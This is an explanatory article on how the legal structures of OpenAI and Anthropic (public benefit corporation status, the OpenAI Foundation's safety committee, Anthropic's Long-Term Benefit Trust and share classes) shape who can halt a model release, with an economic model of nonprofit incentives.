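# How the Mission-Driven Structure of AI Labs Affects Their Products

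## What makes an AI lab mission-driven

Some companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence have written a public purpose into their legal documents, alongside the usual purpose of earning money for shareholders. The best known are OpenAI, maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, maker of Claude. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's stated purpose, in its charter, is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Both companies sell AI to businesses and the public, and have raised very large sums from investors who expect a return. People disagree about whether the legal commitment changes the companies' products or only how the companies describe them.

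A mission-driven lab is an AI developer whose legal documents commit it to a public purpose and give someone power to protect that purpose. Good intentions alone do not make a lab mission-driven. Google featured its motto at the time, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but Ortutay (2026) points out in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the words had no legal force. The motto did not change the duties of Google's directors.

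### The legal forms

In a conventional company, shareholders elect directors, who appoint and supervise the managers. The directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, or for a purpose, rather than for their own gain. In Delaware, where Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated, directors of a conventional company may weigh the interests of workers, customers or the public only so far as this advances the shareholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). A board can therefore spend heavily on safety if it believes an accident would ruin the business, but it cannot knowingly give up shareholders' money for the public's benefit.

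Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty because it was so far above their advisers' estimate of the company's worth.

A nonprofit may earn a surplus, but it may not pay that surplus out to the people who control it, a rule called the nondistribution constraint. It can charge for services, pay salaries and own a business. It has no shareholders and cannot sell shares, so it depends on donations, loans and its own earnings, which is a serious handicap in a field where computing power costs billions of dollars.

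The public benefit corporation (PBC) falls between these two. It is a for-profit company with shareholders, and Delaware has allowed the form since 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit.

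In July 2026, a Delaware court ruled for the first time on what this means for directors. Shareholders of a private PBC had sued over a financing that would raise two investors' stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Directors who sell control of a conventional company must seek the best value reasonably available for its shareholders. The court held that PBC directors must balance all three interests even in such a sale, as Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. If Twitter had been a PBC, the board in Gadinis's hypothetical would therefore have had lawful grounds to turn Musk down.

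The same ruling shows that the PBC form permits directors to give up profit but seldom forces them to. The court dismissed the claims because the statute protects any balancing decision that is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A PBC board will therefore normally have met its duty whether it holds back a risky product or releases it after weighing the risk.

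Public benefit corporations (PBCs) have little track record at the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade publicly or plan to. Ortutay names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, all far smaller than either AI lab.

### Owning shares and holding control

An ordinary share carries a claim on the company's money and a vote on who runs it. Both labs separate these rights. When OpenAI finished reorganizing in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owned 26 percent of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the other 47 percent. Although its stake was slightly smaller than Microsoft's, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our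 structure*.

Anthropic fully separates oversight of its mission from financial gain. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake, holds a special class of stock that elects directors and pays nothing, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public. The idea is that people who guard a mission should not grow richer when the company grows. OpenAI took the opposite view of its Foundation, whose wealth rises with the share price, and describes this as aligning incentives around "impact and growth". The arrangement gives the Foundation more to spend on charity, but it also gives the body that guards OpenAI's mission a reason to want the business to expand.

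A mission-driven structure gives a lab a duty to a purpose and gives someone other than its managers the power to act on that duty. Separating voting power from financial stake is not enough. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* notes that Google has a dual-class share structure, which lets founders keep voting authority with a smaller financial stake. Anthropic's founders will likewise hold 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. Founders with that much power can be as cautious or as reckless as they like, within their duties.

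### How the two labs reached their present form

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company whose work would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers, including Musk and Sam Altman, committed $1 billion. Four years later, OpenAI (2019) explained that it would have to invest billions in computing and hiring, and that no existing legal form allowed it to raise such sums while keeping the mission first. It therefore created a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed agreements that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI had around 100 employees at the time and was focused on research rather than commercial products, so its leaders designed this structure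 before it had many products to govern.

The caps lasted six years. In a May 2025 letter (OpenAI, 2025), Altman, by then the chief executive, wrote that they had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but no longer did in a field with many strong companies, and that serving everyone who wanted the technology would require hundreds of billions of dollars. After discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control. The new structure took effect on October 28, 2025. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the board chair's announcement that day, put the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. The Foundation now shares in all growth from the first dollar and has a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, but it no longer collects everything above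 a cap. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing but had not settled on a date (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

Seven OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to build a company that put safety more clearly first, and in 2021 they set up Anthropic as a PBC. They added the trust in 2023. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, the largest on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company ended the day with a market value of $1.75 trillion.

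One can read both histories as the labs gradually giving in to investors. The labs say that without capital, a developer could not build frontier models, carefully or otherwise, and OpenAI based its explanations of its 2019 and 2025 changes on this argument. The dates and documents are consistent with both readings, so the labs' products matter as further evidence.

### The companies on the other side of the comparison

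The natural comparison is with labs that build similar systems inside conventional companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta develops its own models. xAI, founded by Musk, is now part of his rocket company SpaceX, which listed its shares in June 2026. xAI fits this group least neatly because Altman's letter of May 2025 counted it among the labs organized as PBCs. Even as a PBC, a lab whose founder answers to no separate guardian would meet only half the definition of a mission-driven lab.

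Alphabet and Meta differ from OpenAI and Anthropic in more than their charters. They earn most of their money from advertising and can fund AI from their other businesses, while OpenAI's losses have exceeded its revenue. If Meta and OpenAI treat their users differently, the cause may be their finances rather than their legal form.

Nonprofit developers such as the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle are the extreme case. Ai2 has no shareholders and publishes its models openly. It shows how a developer behaves when no investor expects a return, but it has far less money than the large labs, so its models are less powerful and present fewer hard choices.

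### Where a mission could show in the product

The most visible choice is what to release and to whom. A lab can publish a model immediately, delay it, limit it to vetted users or refuse certain customers. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models once answered almost any question, even a dangerous one, but have since become far more cautious. Kreps wonders whether the labs will loosen those limits as competition grows, including from less restrictive Chinese models.

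A lab also has to fund its free tier, the version of the product people use without paying, because each answer takes computing power. The money can come from subscribers, investors or advertisers, and advertisers care how long people use the product and what the company knows about them. A mission to benefit all of humanity gives the lab a reason to offer free access widely, which increases the bill, and a reason to worry about how to cover it, but does not settle where the money should come from.

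A lab must also decide how accountable to be to people who don't own it. Delaware law requires a PBC to report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, says outsiders can hardly judge how well a PBC governs itself because it has to publish so little. Publicly listed companies must disclose much more, whether or not they are PBCs.

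### Why cause is hard to establish

If mission-driven labs do turn out to be more careful than their rivals, their structure may not be the reason. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they cared about safety, and they chose a legal form afterwards. In *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, Huamani (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei said on the day of the listing that the idea of a public benefit corporation "spoke" to them. The same people might have made the same products under an ordinary charter. Researchers call this selection, meaning that the companies that adopt a structure differ from the rest before they adopt it.

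Defenders of the structure can reasonably reply that it is a safeguard for when the founders have left or investors grow impatient. The founders wanted the obligation "baked into" the company, in Daniela Amodei's words. On this view, the structure preserves values the company already has, so years of good behavior under the original leaders would be little evidence of whether it works. Anthropic has had public shareholders only since November 2026.

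A lab's business can also shape its structure. OpenAI changed its legal form in 2019 and again in 2025 because its plans required more capital than the old form could attract. When a company's products and charter change together, the charter may have changed in response to the products. There are only two large labs of this kind, so no statistical method can average out such differences.

A further complication is that companies often have commercial reasons to be cautious. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI accident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. Directors who cared only about the share price would want to avoid such an accident. A reputation for safety may also attract customers, and critics have questioned how heavily Anthropic stresses the dangers of AI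 while presenting itself as the answer to them.

Directors of a conventional company may protect the public whenever this also serves shareholders, so conventional and mission-driven companies can behave identically when caution is profitable. Their directors' duties differ when caution loses money. Kreps similarly argues that the real test for Anthropic comes when public benefit "becomes costly". The strongest evidence that a lab is mission-driven is therefore a product decision that gave up revenue, speed or market share the company could have had. This evidence is strongest when a conventional rival in the same position chose differently, because the rival's choice is the best available guide to what a company seeking only profit would have done.

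Anthropic's dispute with the US military looks like a case of a lab accepting a commercial loss for its mission. The company rejected a term that would have let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. The loss is real, but its size depends on how many other customers admired the refusal. Interpreting it also requires knowing how rival labs responded to the same demand.

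Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) could lead some investors to discount the stock. That would make sense only if they expected the company's duty to the public benefit to cost them money. The high first-day price does not rule out a discount, since nobody knows what the price would have been under a conventional charter.

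When a lab gives up revenue, a commercial motive becomes a much less likely explanation for the decision. The founders' values could still explain it, since founders with a voting majority can give up revenue under any charter. Stronger evidence that the structure matters would be a board or trustees using their legal power against management's wishes, as OpenAI's nonprofit board did when it dismissed Altman for a few days in November 2023, or managers changing a product because they expected such an intervention. These interventions are rare, and people outside the company seldom see evidence that managers acted in anticipation of one.

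## What the charters and agreements of OpenAI and Anthropic require

A board or trust can overrule a company's managers only if the company's legal documents give it that power. On paper, a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can directly halt a model's release. Anthropic's trustees usually have to work through the directors they elect, but the trustees are more separate from the company than most of OpenAI's nonprofit directors.

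### The states' conditions for OpenAI

State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI began as one. To reorganize in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and both set conditions. Two documents contain OpenAI's commitments to them, the restructuring agreements. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed contract that ends only if both sides agree in writing. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out Delaware's conditions. Attorney General Kathy Jennings had opened her review a year earlier, after news that OpenAI planned to convert its nonprofit into a for-profit company. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

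The agreements also make OpenAI report more often and more openly than Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation (PBC). OpenAI Group, the operating company, must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Its senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year.

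### Safety decisions and the mission

For most business decisions, such as what to charge or where to build a data center, OpenAI Group's directors follow the ordinary rule for public benefit corporations and balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people affected, and the public benefit. On safety and security issues, the agreements require directors to consider only the mission, and they may not weigh shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". OpenAI has written this requirement into OpenAI Group's charter.

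Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help criminals break into banks, and fixing the problem would take three months and cost $1 billion in sales. Directors of a conventional company could accept the loss only if they thought it would serve shareholders in the long run. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the lost sales against the danger. OpenAI Group's directors would not be allowed to consider the shareholders' loss at all.

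Anthropic's directors have the duty of ordinary PBC directors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the company priced its shares, describes this duty as balancing the same three interests. The directors may give up the billion dollars, or they may decide that the danger is too small to justify doing so. OpenAI's directors therefore have a stricter duty on safety.

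The rule excludes shareholders' interests as a reason for releasing a model, but directors still have to judge what the mission needs. Their duty to the mission does not require them to be as cautious as possible. A director could honestly conclude that humanity would gain more from having the model now, or that OpenAI cannot pursue its mission without the revenue.

OpenAI has also changed the wording of its mission in the US tax returns its nonprofit files each year. In the return for 2023, the mission was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. In the return for 2024, it was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The new wording omits "safely" and the clause about financial return, which dated from OpenAI's founding announcement in 2015.

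The new wording in OpenAI's tax return probably doesn't change its directors' duties, because California's agreement defines the mission by the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. Jennings's office describes that mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of the technology. The tax returns are better evidence of how OpenAI chose to present itself than of its directors' duties.

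Anthropic has revised its purpose too. In its 2021 charter, the purpose was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), a software developer who read copies obtained from the state of Delaware. In the current charter, it is humanity's long-term benefit.

### What counts as a safety issue

OpenAI's stricter duty applies only to "safety and security issues", a phrase the agreements never define. A delay over hacking risk clearly qualifies. It is harder to classify advertising to free users, a chatbot design that encourages very long conversations, or a sale to the military. California's agreement also commits OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers, but sets no standard for how far it must go.

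The agreements specify only that safety issues include every action and decision that members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, take in that role. This could mean that a matter becomes a safety issue once the committee takes it up, which would let the committee largely set its own scope. It could also mean that the committee can take up only what other documents already allow.

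Those other documents are not public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates critical of the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to publish them and to disclose whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. In its earlier *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the campaign welcomed the mission-only rule as the most important concession the states won. It regretted only that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions where profit and mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

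### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's safety framework would permit the release. A safety framework is a lab's published rules for testing models and for the safeguards required before training or release continues.

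California's agreement also calls for a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. An approval right is stronger than a power to halt because a tied vote would block a release instead of letting it go ahead. A tie was possible when the new structure took effect because the committee had four members, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with Tyler Whitmer, one of the campaign's lawyers.

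Outsiders cannot tell how a tie would be resolved, because OpenAI has not published the contract. It also has not published the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. The agreement describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, but outsiders do not know what that practice was.

On paper, the committee has good access to information. Its chair may observe every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and board committees. The chair also receives whatever the directors receive and any further material on safety. OpenAI Group must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, models and research access it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

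These terms partly answer the objection that a few part-time directors could never assess a frontier model, but the Foundation has to ask for the help. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

### The Foundation's power over directors

Only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but it shares the power to remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

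If each share carried one vote, the Foundation's 26 percent stake in October 2025 meant that removing a director it wanted to keep would have taken the votes of about nine-tenths of the other shares. The other shareholders can therefore remove a director who gives up too much profit if nearly all of them agree, but they cannot choose one who will give up less, because the Foundation appoints the successor.

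OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission in the charter, to sell the company or its main assets, or to create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors. Before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a cut in its own power to appoint directors, it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice. This gives the state time to investigate at the Foundation's expense, but the notice requirement alone does not let the state block the change.

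All of these powers come from a special class of stock, which the Foundation's board may give up. The terms could also change by agreement. A law professor told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 terms.

OpenAI once reserved AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern, but the Foundation now has no such right beyond its safety powers and its power over directors. OpenAI has kept its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, and the agreements require OpenAI Group to publish it and use its principles. In the Charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This commitment is not in the certificate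 of incorporation, where Not For Private Gain argues it would have to be to bind the company legally.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation's power over directors is useful only if its board sometimes disagrees with OpenAI Group's. In October 2025 the two boards had the same members, except that Zico Kolter, a computer science professor who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, sat only on the Foundation's. Bret Taylor chairs both.

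A director who sits on both boards owes a duty to the mission when acting for the Foundation. When acting for OpenAI Group, the same person must balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests, except on safety. If the Foundation wanted to dismiss OpenAI Group's board, most of the Foundation's directors would be voting on their own removal. The states' modest remedies require these directors to take annual training on both sets of duties and bar the SSC's chair from sitting on OpenAI Group's board.

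Some overlap may be useful, because directors who attend the company's meetings know more about its plans than outsiders would. Having the SSC's chair attend as an observer provides much of this benefit without the conflict, because an observer hears the discussion but has no vote and no duty to shareholders.

The agreements also gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not named one by September 2026, and that the two directors added that July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano.

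Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems act as people intend, and led similar research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will also join the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and observe OpenAI Group's board without a vote.

His appointment meets Delaware's condition, which requires two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not sit on the company's board. California requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the chair. A strict reader could take "current" to mean someone already on the board in October 2025, but Not For Private Gain does not read it that way.

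Kolter was the only OpenAI Foundation director without a seat on OpenAI Group's board in October 2025, so the SSC's other three members must have sat on both boards. If none of them has left, then with Christiano added, two of the committee's five members lack a Group seat. The three who sit on both boards would still be a majority of the committee, which can halt a release.

OpenAI Group's board must also have a majority of independent directors, but the board decides which directors' outside ties compromise their judgment. Sam Altman is the only director who works for the company, but Not For Private Gain points out that Vélez and Vince each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

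### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) by choice. It was never a charity, so it did not have to negotiate its structure with an attorney general as OpenAI did. The company said at the time that the law allows directors of a public benefit corporation to weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to the public. It intended the trust to supply that accountability.

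Anthropic's November 2026 share sale changed how control of the company is divided. Anthropic now has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The table follows the description in Anthropic's November filing.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on the company's money |
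| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

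Class N stock lets a business partner own a large part of Anthropic without voting in its elections. The shares generally convert to Class A when the partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. OpenAI's Class N stock serves a different purpose, which is to give the Foundation its power over directors.

Class F is a single share that always carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, so Anthropic can sell more stock without weakening the founders' control. The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of all directors outside Class T. The founders' majority comes from this share rather than the size of their investment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2 percent of the company before the sale, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

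### Who fills the seven board seats

Anthropic writes on the cover of its filing that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. Ortutay's account for the Associated Press describes a weaker trust. The trust elects three directors on its own. Other shareholders elect another three, and the founders have a majority of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must consent to any appointment or removal.

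The two accounts are compatible. The seventh director belongs to Class T, giving that class four of the seven seats. The trust can act alone on three of those four and needs the committee's consent for the other. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, likewise says the charter gives the trust the right to elect a majority, with additional approval requirements for one seat. The word "generally" on the cover allows for that exception.

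In practice, the trust and the founders can each count on choosing three directors, and neither can fill the seventh seat alone. The seventh director could still side against the founders, because they could not bring in a replacement unless the trust nominated one.

Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The trust's formal majority has thus allowed a founder to help decide whether the trust can fill its fourth seat.

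The trust seems to have had more freedom in electing directors before the share sale. In early October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described a charter under which the trust elected four of seven directors, with no mention of a committee's consent. The trust had filled only three of its seats, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The chief executive could break a tied vote, so an empty seventh seat favors the founders if that rule still applies.

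### What the trustees can do themselves

The trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs it. The newest trustee is the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported his arrival in October.

Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that the trustees cannot make everyday decisions for the company's managers or even for the directors they elect. If the trustees oppose a decision, their main recourse is to dismiss directors, but Gadinis warned that they might not be able to dismiss a majority.

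They do have one more direct role in releases. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans can go ahead. But the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

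This rule is a real check on an argument that a company racing its competitors will often want to make. Sharma calls such safeguards substantive, but asks who ensures that approvals come before release and how a dispute among managers, the board and the trust would be resolved. The rule is also in a company policy, which is easier to change than a charter.

### How others can overrule or end the trust

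From the beginning, the designers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust allowed a supermajority of stockholders to bypass it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which they published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes this as a protection for stockholders' interests. The required supermajority increases over time, as the technology becomes more powerful and the need for commitment grows. In June 2026, Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement.

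For years, outsiders did not know the threshold. One older version of the charter mentions 85 percent of the voting power, excluding the trust's own stock, but the online analysis *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* could not establish that this was the supermajority Anthropic meant. loops found no override in the charter that applied just before the sale. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent, so any means of overriding the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic did not publish until October, when it filed the agreement with its prospectus.

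Since the sale, the founders and employees have had the most power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. That would explain why Anthropic created Class E stock, which gives employees a vote on a few matters and nothing else. Public investors have much less power because they cannot form a majority in the general vote without the founders.

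It is hard to predict whether employees would protect the trust. Many own shares and would lose money from a long delay, but some joined because of the mission. Because they work for the founders, they are a less independent check than outside investors, though perhaps a more safety-minded one.

The balance will shift once most of the founders have left and their special share has ended. Anthropic's directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so an outsider could not replace the whole board in one election. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. According to KSL, the company has also planned for the trust's stock passing to someone with no commitment to the mission. Directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

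### Stopping a release at each lab

Suppose a model has passed its lab's tests and managers want to release it next week, but one person with a duty to protect the mission thinks it is too dangerous. At OpenAI, suppose this person is a member of the SSC.

1. The member has to persuade colleagues on the committee, since nobody can halt a release alone. If the unpublished contract requires the committee's approval, denying the release a majority may be enough.
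2. The committee orders a halt. OpenAI Group's managers and directors must comply, even though the model met the framework's thresholds.
3. Shareholders cannot reverse the order. The Foundation's full board might be able to, by changing the committee's membership. It would have to warn California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority.
4. The Foundation can replace any OpenAI Group director who resists. Shareholders can try to remove company directors who supported the halt, but they cannot remove Kolter or Christiano, who have no seat on that board.

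At Anthropic, let the person be a trustee.

1. The trustee has to persuade the other trustees. Even if all five agree, they normally cannot order a halt. The exception is a release that needs their approval because Anthropic's case for it relies on the risks other companies already pose.
2. The trustees take their concern to the board. With all seven seats filled, it takes four directors to overrule the chief executive, so the three whom the trust elects alone are not enough.
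3. The directors do not have to agree with the trustees. They must balance three interests, and the law protects them if they weigh the danger carefully and release the model anyway.
4. The trust can replace three directors on its own, and the seventh only with the nominating committee's consent. The founders' votes decide who fills the remaining three seats.
5. If the trust persists, the founders and employees together can overrule it.

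OpenAI's process for stopping a model is much faster. A majority of a small committee can block the release that week, while Anthropic's trustees might still be replacing directors when the model is released. Managers at either lab can also hold a model back themselves, so these powers matter only when managers want to release it.

Anthropic's trustees are more independent than OpenAI's committee members. The trustees have no financial stake, and their job is separate from the board's. Most of OpenAI's committee members probably also sit on the company's board, and the Foundation they represent gains when the share price rises. Not For Private Gain argues that the Foundation's right to extra shares after a steep rise could bias the committee toward speed. Neither lab has given anyone fully separate from the company direct power to halt releases.

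### Powers and their use

Critics doubt that an oversight body with close ties to a company will ever use its powers. When OpenAI completed its restructuring, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory because there is no evidence" of it ever imposing its values on the business. He overstated the point, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, although he returned within days. Kolter has since testified that the SSC formally requested model delays twice, which the agreements do not show.

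An unused power can still influence managers who expect it to be used, or it can be worthless, and the legal text would be the same either way. Anthropic's trust has used its power to appoint directors, and Anthropic announced Narasimhan as one of the trust's choices. But appointing a respected executive requires no sacrifice from the company, so it is weak evidence that the trustees would remove a director over a profitable release.

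## What economic theory predicts

Economists studied limits on profit-taking long before AI labs existed, to explain why nonprofits survive in markets where ordinary companies could sell the same service. In 1980, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed an explanation called contract failure. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an article by the law professors Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund, describes it as the leading economic theory of nonprofits.

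Buyers sometimes cannot judge the quality of what they are paying for, and no contract can specify it well enough for a court to enforce. For example, parents who pay a nursery in advance cannot easily tell whether it will save money by hiring worse teachers. An owner who can keep the savings has a reason to hire them. The nondistribution constraint bars the people who run a nonprofit from keeping such savings, which gives parents some reason to trust a nonprofit nursery.

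Chatbot users are in a similar position. They can tell whether an answer is useful, but not how thoroughly the lab tested the model for dangerous abilities, what the lab does with their conversations, or whether it trained the model to flatter them so that they come back.

### How a limit on profit can raise quality

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turned Hansmann's argument into a small model. A founder sells one unit of a product, collects the price, and only then chooses the quality, q. Producing quality q costs c(q), and each further improvement costs more than the last. The founder also suffers a personal loss, b, for every unit by which quality falls short of an ideal level. This loss could be a damaged reputation or a bad conscience.

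The founder of a for-profit company keeps what is left of the price after costs. Raising quality by one unit costs the marginal cost, c′(q), and spares the founder a loss of b. The founder therefore improves the product until c′(q) = b.

The founder of a nonprofit cannot take the surplus as income and can enjoy it only as perquisites, such as better offices or shorter working days. A dollar of perquisites is worth only d dollars of cash to the founder, where d is less than 1. Each dollar spent on quality therefore takes only d dollars of value from the founder, who raises quality until d × c′(q) = b, or c′(q) = b/d. Since d is less than 1, quality is higher than it would be in a for-profit firm.

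Suppose c(q) = q²/2, so that the marginal cost is q, and let b = 2 and d = 0.5. The for-profit founder then chooses a quality of 2, while the nonprofit founder chooses 2/0.5, or 4. The founders care equally about quality and differ only in what they can do with the money.

Even a selfish founder might start a nonprofit, because customers pay more when they expect better quality. Suppose customers will pay 20 for the ideal quality of 4, and 5 less for each unit they expect quality to fall short.

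| | For-profit | Nonprofit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 2 | 4 |
| Price | 10 | 20 |
| Cost of production | 2 | 8 |
| Surplus | 8 | 12 |
| Worth of the surplus to the founder | 8 | 6 |
| Personal cost of low quality | 4 | 0 |
| Founder's total gain | 4 | 6 |

The founder does better by giving up the right to the profit. But if customers will pay 40 instead of 20 for the ideal product, the for-profit founder gains 24 and the nonprofit founder only 16. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit, because perquisites are a poor substitute for that much cash.

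OpenAI's history fits this prediction, since the company loosened its limits on profit as it became more valuable. The model can explain this even if nobody at OpenAI changed their values. But the founder in the model never has to raise capital, so the model cannot rule out OpenAI's own explanation that it needed to.

### Whose incentives count at an AI lab

Glaeser and Shleifer did not write about AI companies, so anyone applying their model to one has to decide whose d to use. Founders and employees with large shareholdings can turn profit into cash by selling shares, so their d is near 1. Trustees with no financial stake have a d near 0. With the same costs as before, someone with a d of 1 would choose a quality of 2, and someone with a d of 0.1 would choose 20.

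A public benefit corporation (PBC) can pay dividends, and its shareholders can sell their shares like any others, so PBC status does not reduce what anyone gains from each dollar of profit. If the nondistribution argument applies to Anthropic at all, it applies through the five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trustees normally choose directors, while most product releases are decided by people who hold shares.

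The directors of the OpenAI Foundation fall somewhere in between. When the Foundation's stake rises in value, they cannot keep the gain for themselves, but they can spend it on causes they care about, which they may value highly. The model's forecast is therefore mixed, because Anthropic's trustees have better incentives but OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power over releases.

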